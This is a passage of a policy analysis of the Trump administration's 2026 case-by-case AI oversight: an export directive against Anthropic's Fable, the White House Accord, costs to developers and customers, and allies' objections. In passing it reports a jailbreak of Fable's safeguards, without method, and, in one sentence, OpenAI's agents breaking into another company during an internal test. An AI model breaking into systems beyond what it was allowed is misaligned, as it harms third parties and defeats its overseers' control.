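| Export control directive, 12 June | Amazon's report of a jailbreak | Officials worried about cyberattacks, including the NSA | Commerce Department letter | 18 days |
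| White House Accord, 29 September | AI agents' attacks and other incidents | Mainly accelerationists | Voluntary pledge | Still in force |

The administration's account fits the June order and the Accord well. Both responded to security problems and relied on companies' consent. Trump has also never imposed a compulsory testing rule on all developers.

The directive fits the account less well than it first appears. Commerce named a problem and withdrew the directive after Anthropic added a safeguard. But a month later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company, a much more serious incident than the Fable jailbreak, and Commerce is not known to have put OpenAI's models under export control. The difference may be justified, because the attack came from an internal test of an unreleased model and cutting off foreign customers would not have stopped it. Without published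 criteria, though, nobody outside the government can tell whether officials applied the same standard to both companies.

The cancelled signing is the hardest decision to reconcile with a steady policy, because the draft order was already voluntary and the risk from Mythos was much the same on 21 May as on 2 June. It is also hard to reconcile Commerce's approval of H200 sales to Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as a Chinese military company, with its later decision to bar Canadians from using Fable. Officials can defend each of these two decisions separately, but if "targeted security action" covers both, the phrase is little help in predicting the next one.

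A government that planned to rely on targeted security work would also likely protect the agencies that do it. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and proposed taking another $700 million from its budget. CISA planned to hire more than 300 people for critical posts, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein, but it had lost about 1,000.

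The factional explanation fits the cancelled signing best. It also fits the H200 sales, since Sacks and Jensen Huang had direct access to Trump, while the Republican committee chairs who opposed the sales had less influence. It explains the Anthropic ban much less well, because the ban grew out of a quarrel between the Pentagon and a supplier. The directive is also hard to explain this way, because Sacks and Bessent, who usually disagree about oversight, both supported action against Fable. Influence has not alternated on every question either, since no faction has persuaded Trump to back binding safety rules for all developers.

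A preference for discretion fits more of the six decisions than any other explanation. Even the H200 rule increased discretion, by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The June order is the main exception, because it gave named agencies deadlines and a standing procedure. Steve Bannon welcomed it as the "first time it's on a piece of paper" (quoted in The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*). But the administration then kept the resulting framework private, which preserved much of its freedom to act.

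Another difficulty with this explanation is that the White House asked Congress for a national AI standard, which a president opposed to all general rules would not do, although that request was mostly about removing state laws. The explanation also accounts for the form of Trump's decisions better than their direction. Knowing that he likes discretion would not have helped anyone predict whether he would let Nvidia sell the H200.

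Punishment of disfavoured companies explains the Anthropic ban if Lin is right about the facts, though the appeals court in Washington saw no retaliation in the Pentagon's related order. Punishment only partly explains the directive. Anthropic's relations with the White House were already poor, and its tests suggested that weaker models could do what Fable had done. But two weeks later officials also pressed OpenAI to limit its new model, though OpenAI's president was a major Trump donor. The main difference was that OpenAI received a request rather than a legal order. Punishment does not help explain the June order or the Accord, which Anthropic signed alongside its competitors.

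The most plausible reading combines two of the explanations. Trump's preference for discretion explains the choice of instruments, and access to him explains some of the timing and results. Hostility to Anthropic probably mattered in February, but it isn't needed to explain most of what followed. A developer who accepted this reading would expect no general licensing law from Trump, but could not rule out a sudden restriction on its own model.

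Some supporters of light regulation are just as unsure what the policy is. A commentary in the Washington Examiner called the turn towards oversight an overcorrection and asked whether an administration that reacts this way to every advance "ever really" had a policy.

### What case-by-case action offers

The best argument for discretion is speed. Anthropic's models were offline about a day after Amazon's chief executive raised the alarm, whereas a regulation with public comment usually takes months. Officials could also reverse the decision quickly when the facts changed.

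A fixed review can be slow even when it works as planned. Frazier and Rozenshtein support government testing but accept that the 90-day period in the May draft would have been a real burden on developers. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, testers would have had to run several reviews at once, and it was unclear whether CAISI had enough staff.

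But the government acted quickly in June only because Jassy happened to mention the jailbreak during a call about something else. A published duty to report serious flaws would have given officials a more dependable warning, and they could still have acted within a day. The Brennan Center also points out that Commerce acted before the testing process in the June order could have started, so officials had no agreed procedure for checking Amazon's claim.

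Secrecy is a second advantage. If the government explains exactly how someone got past a model's safeguards, it may teach others to do the same. As with the NSA's benchmarks, this risk is a better reason to withhold technical evidence than to withhold the criteria for restricting a model. It is a poor reason to keep details from the developer that has to fix the safeguards.

Case-by-case action may also spare smaller companies the expense of audits and reports, which is proportionately greater for a start-up than for OpenAI. The known reviews have covered only leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But a published rule can also exempt small companies by setting a threshold, as Biden's reporting requirement did.

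Smaller organisations can also lose out when officials choose who gets a model early. Frazier and Rozenshtein warn that those left off the list of trusted partners may be less prepared for new cyberattacks.

### Costs for developers and customers

The two known delays were short, both under the 30 days that a developer might spend in voluntary review. Fable was unavailable for 19 days. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, and the government's approval for a wide launch was reported 12 days later, on 8 July.

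The uncertainty probably did more harm than the lost days, because neither company could plan for the interruption or know how long it would last. The Next Web (2026) reports that OpenAI had to begin its launch with roughly 20 government-approved partners, the first such launch by a US company. Paul Lekas of the Software and Information Industry Association, whose members include leading AI companies, said there was "a real need for a formal process" and wanted to avoid one-off licences.

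Companies may be understating their concerns. According to PYMNTS, industry representatives told Politico they were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. An adviser who works with major developers said the developers seemed to be "walking on eggshells". Basu reports that people inside AI companies also fear that warnings about catastrophic risk will come to be treated as opposition to Trump. If companies are holding back, discretion could leave the oversight advocates with less of the information they want.

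Unequal treatment is harder to measure while the framework and the list of partners remain secret. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, imagines the government giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and denying it to the Democrats. He offers no evidence that this has happened.

A developer also has little chance of correcting unequal treatment in court, given the limits on challenging export decisions. The disclosure and court review that Conner wants would help with orders like the June directive, but judges would still struggle to review a request that a company had accepted.

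The directive created a new kind of business risk for customers. According to Axios, the research firm Gartner said it was the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and warned that it would probably not be the last. The warning gives companies a reason to keep a second supplier, which costs money even if the government never intervenes again. It doesn't show that customers left Anthropic.

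Some customers were using Mythos to protect essential services. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that the directive removed access from about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, in sectors including energy, water and health. In an open letter described by the Bulgarian article *След забраната*, more than 170 technology executives argued that the restrictions took the best tools from security specialists while China's abilities were advancing quickly. The administration answered that it had to deal with the security problem first, although doing so hurt some of the defenders it wanted to help.

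### How allies responded

Allied governments objected mainly to being cut off without warning. Britain asked for an exemption and Washington refused, according to *След забраната*. The European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", as The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports. Canada's prime minister saw a wider risk in relying on a few American companies, according to Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7*.

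President Emmanuel Macron of France gave the fullest response. He said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist". Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) reports his warning that American AI companies could lose value if they can switch off access overnight. He promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

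The Trump administration did not dismiss these concerns. At the G7 summit, Lutnick discussed access to advanced models for "trusted partners", which might be countries or companies. A White House official said the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies", according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. But Clubic reports that the summit ended without an agreement. When Commerce first eased the directive on 26 June, the organisations that regained access to Mythos were American.

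The directive's effect is difficult to separate from plans that allies already had. The European Commission had announced measures to build up European technology earlier that month. The directive strengthened the argument for such plans, but statements made in the week of a shutdown don't show that governments or companies later changed suppliers.

They also have few alternatives in the short term. Clemens Fuest, who heads Germany's ifo economic research institute, said Europe controls less than 5% of the world's AI infrastructure, compared with 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Researchers quoted by The Decoder disagreed about what to do. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint European investment modeled on the aircraft maker Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubted that Europe could compete with Fable or Mythos, and recommended securing access through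 contracts backed by credible trade threats.

Accelerationists argue that chip controls encourage China to build replacements. If they are right, cutting allies off from American models should encourage those allies to build their own, though Europe would need years because it is starting from a weak position.

Published criteria would let an ally see in advance when it might lose access, so that it could negotiate an exemption or arrange a substitute for a hospital or a power company. They would not remove every allied objection, because a government can discriminate against its partners openly. Biden's diffusion rule was public, but it would have limited how many chips various countries could buy.

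The government could also publish its procedure while keeping the technical evidence secret. The 2018 supply-chain act already sets out such a procedure, but the appeals court upheld Hegseth's order although he had given Anthropic no hearing. Companies would gain little from a published procedure for restricting models if judges excused officials for ignoring it.
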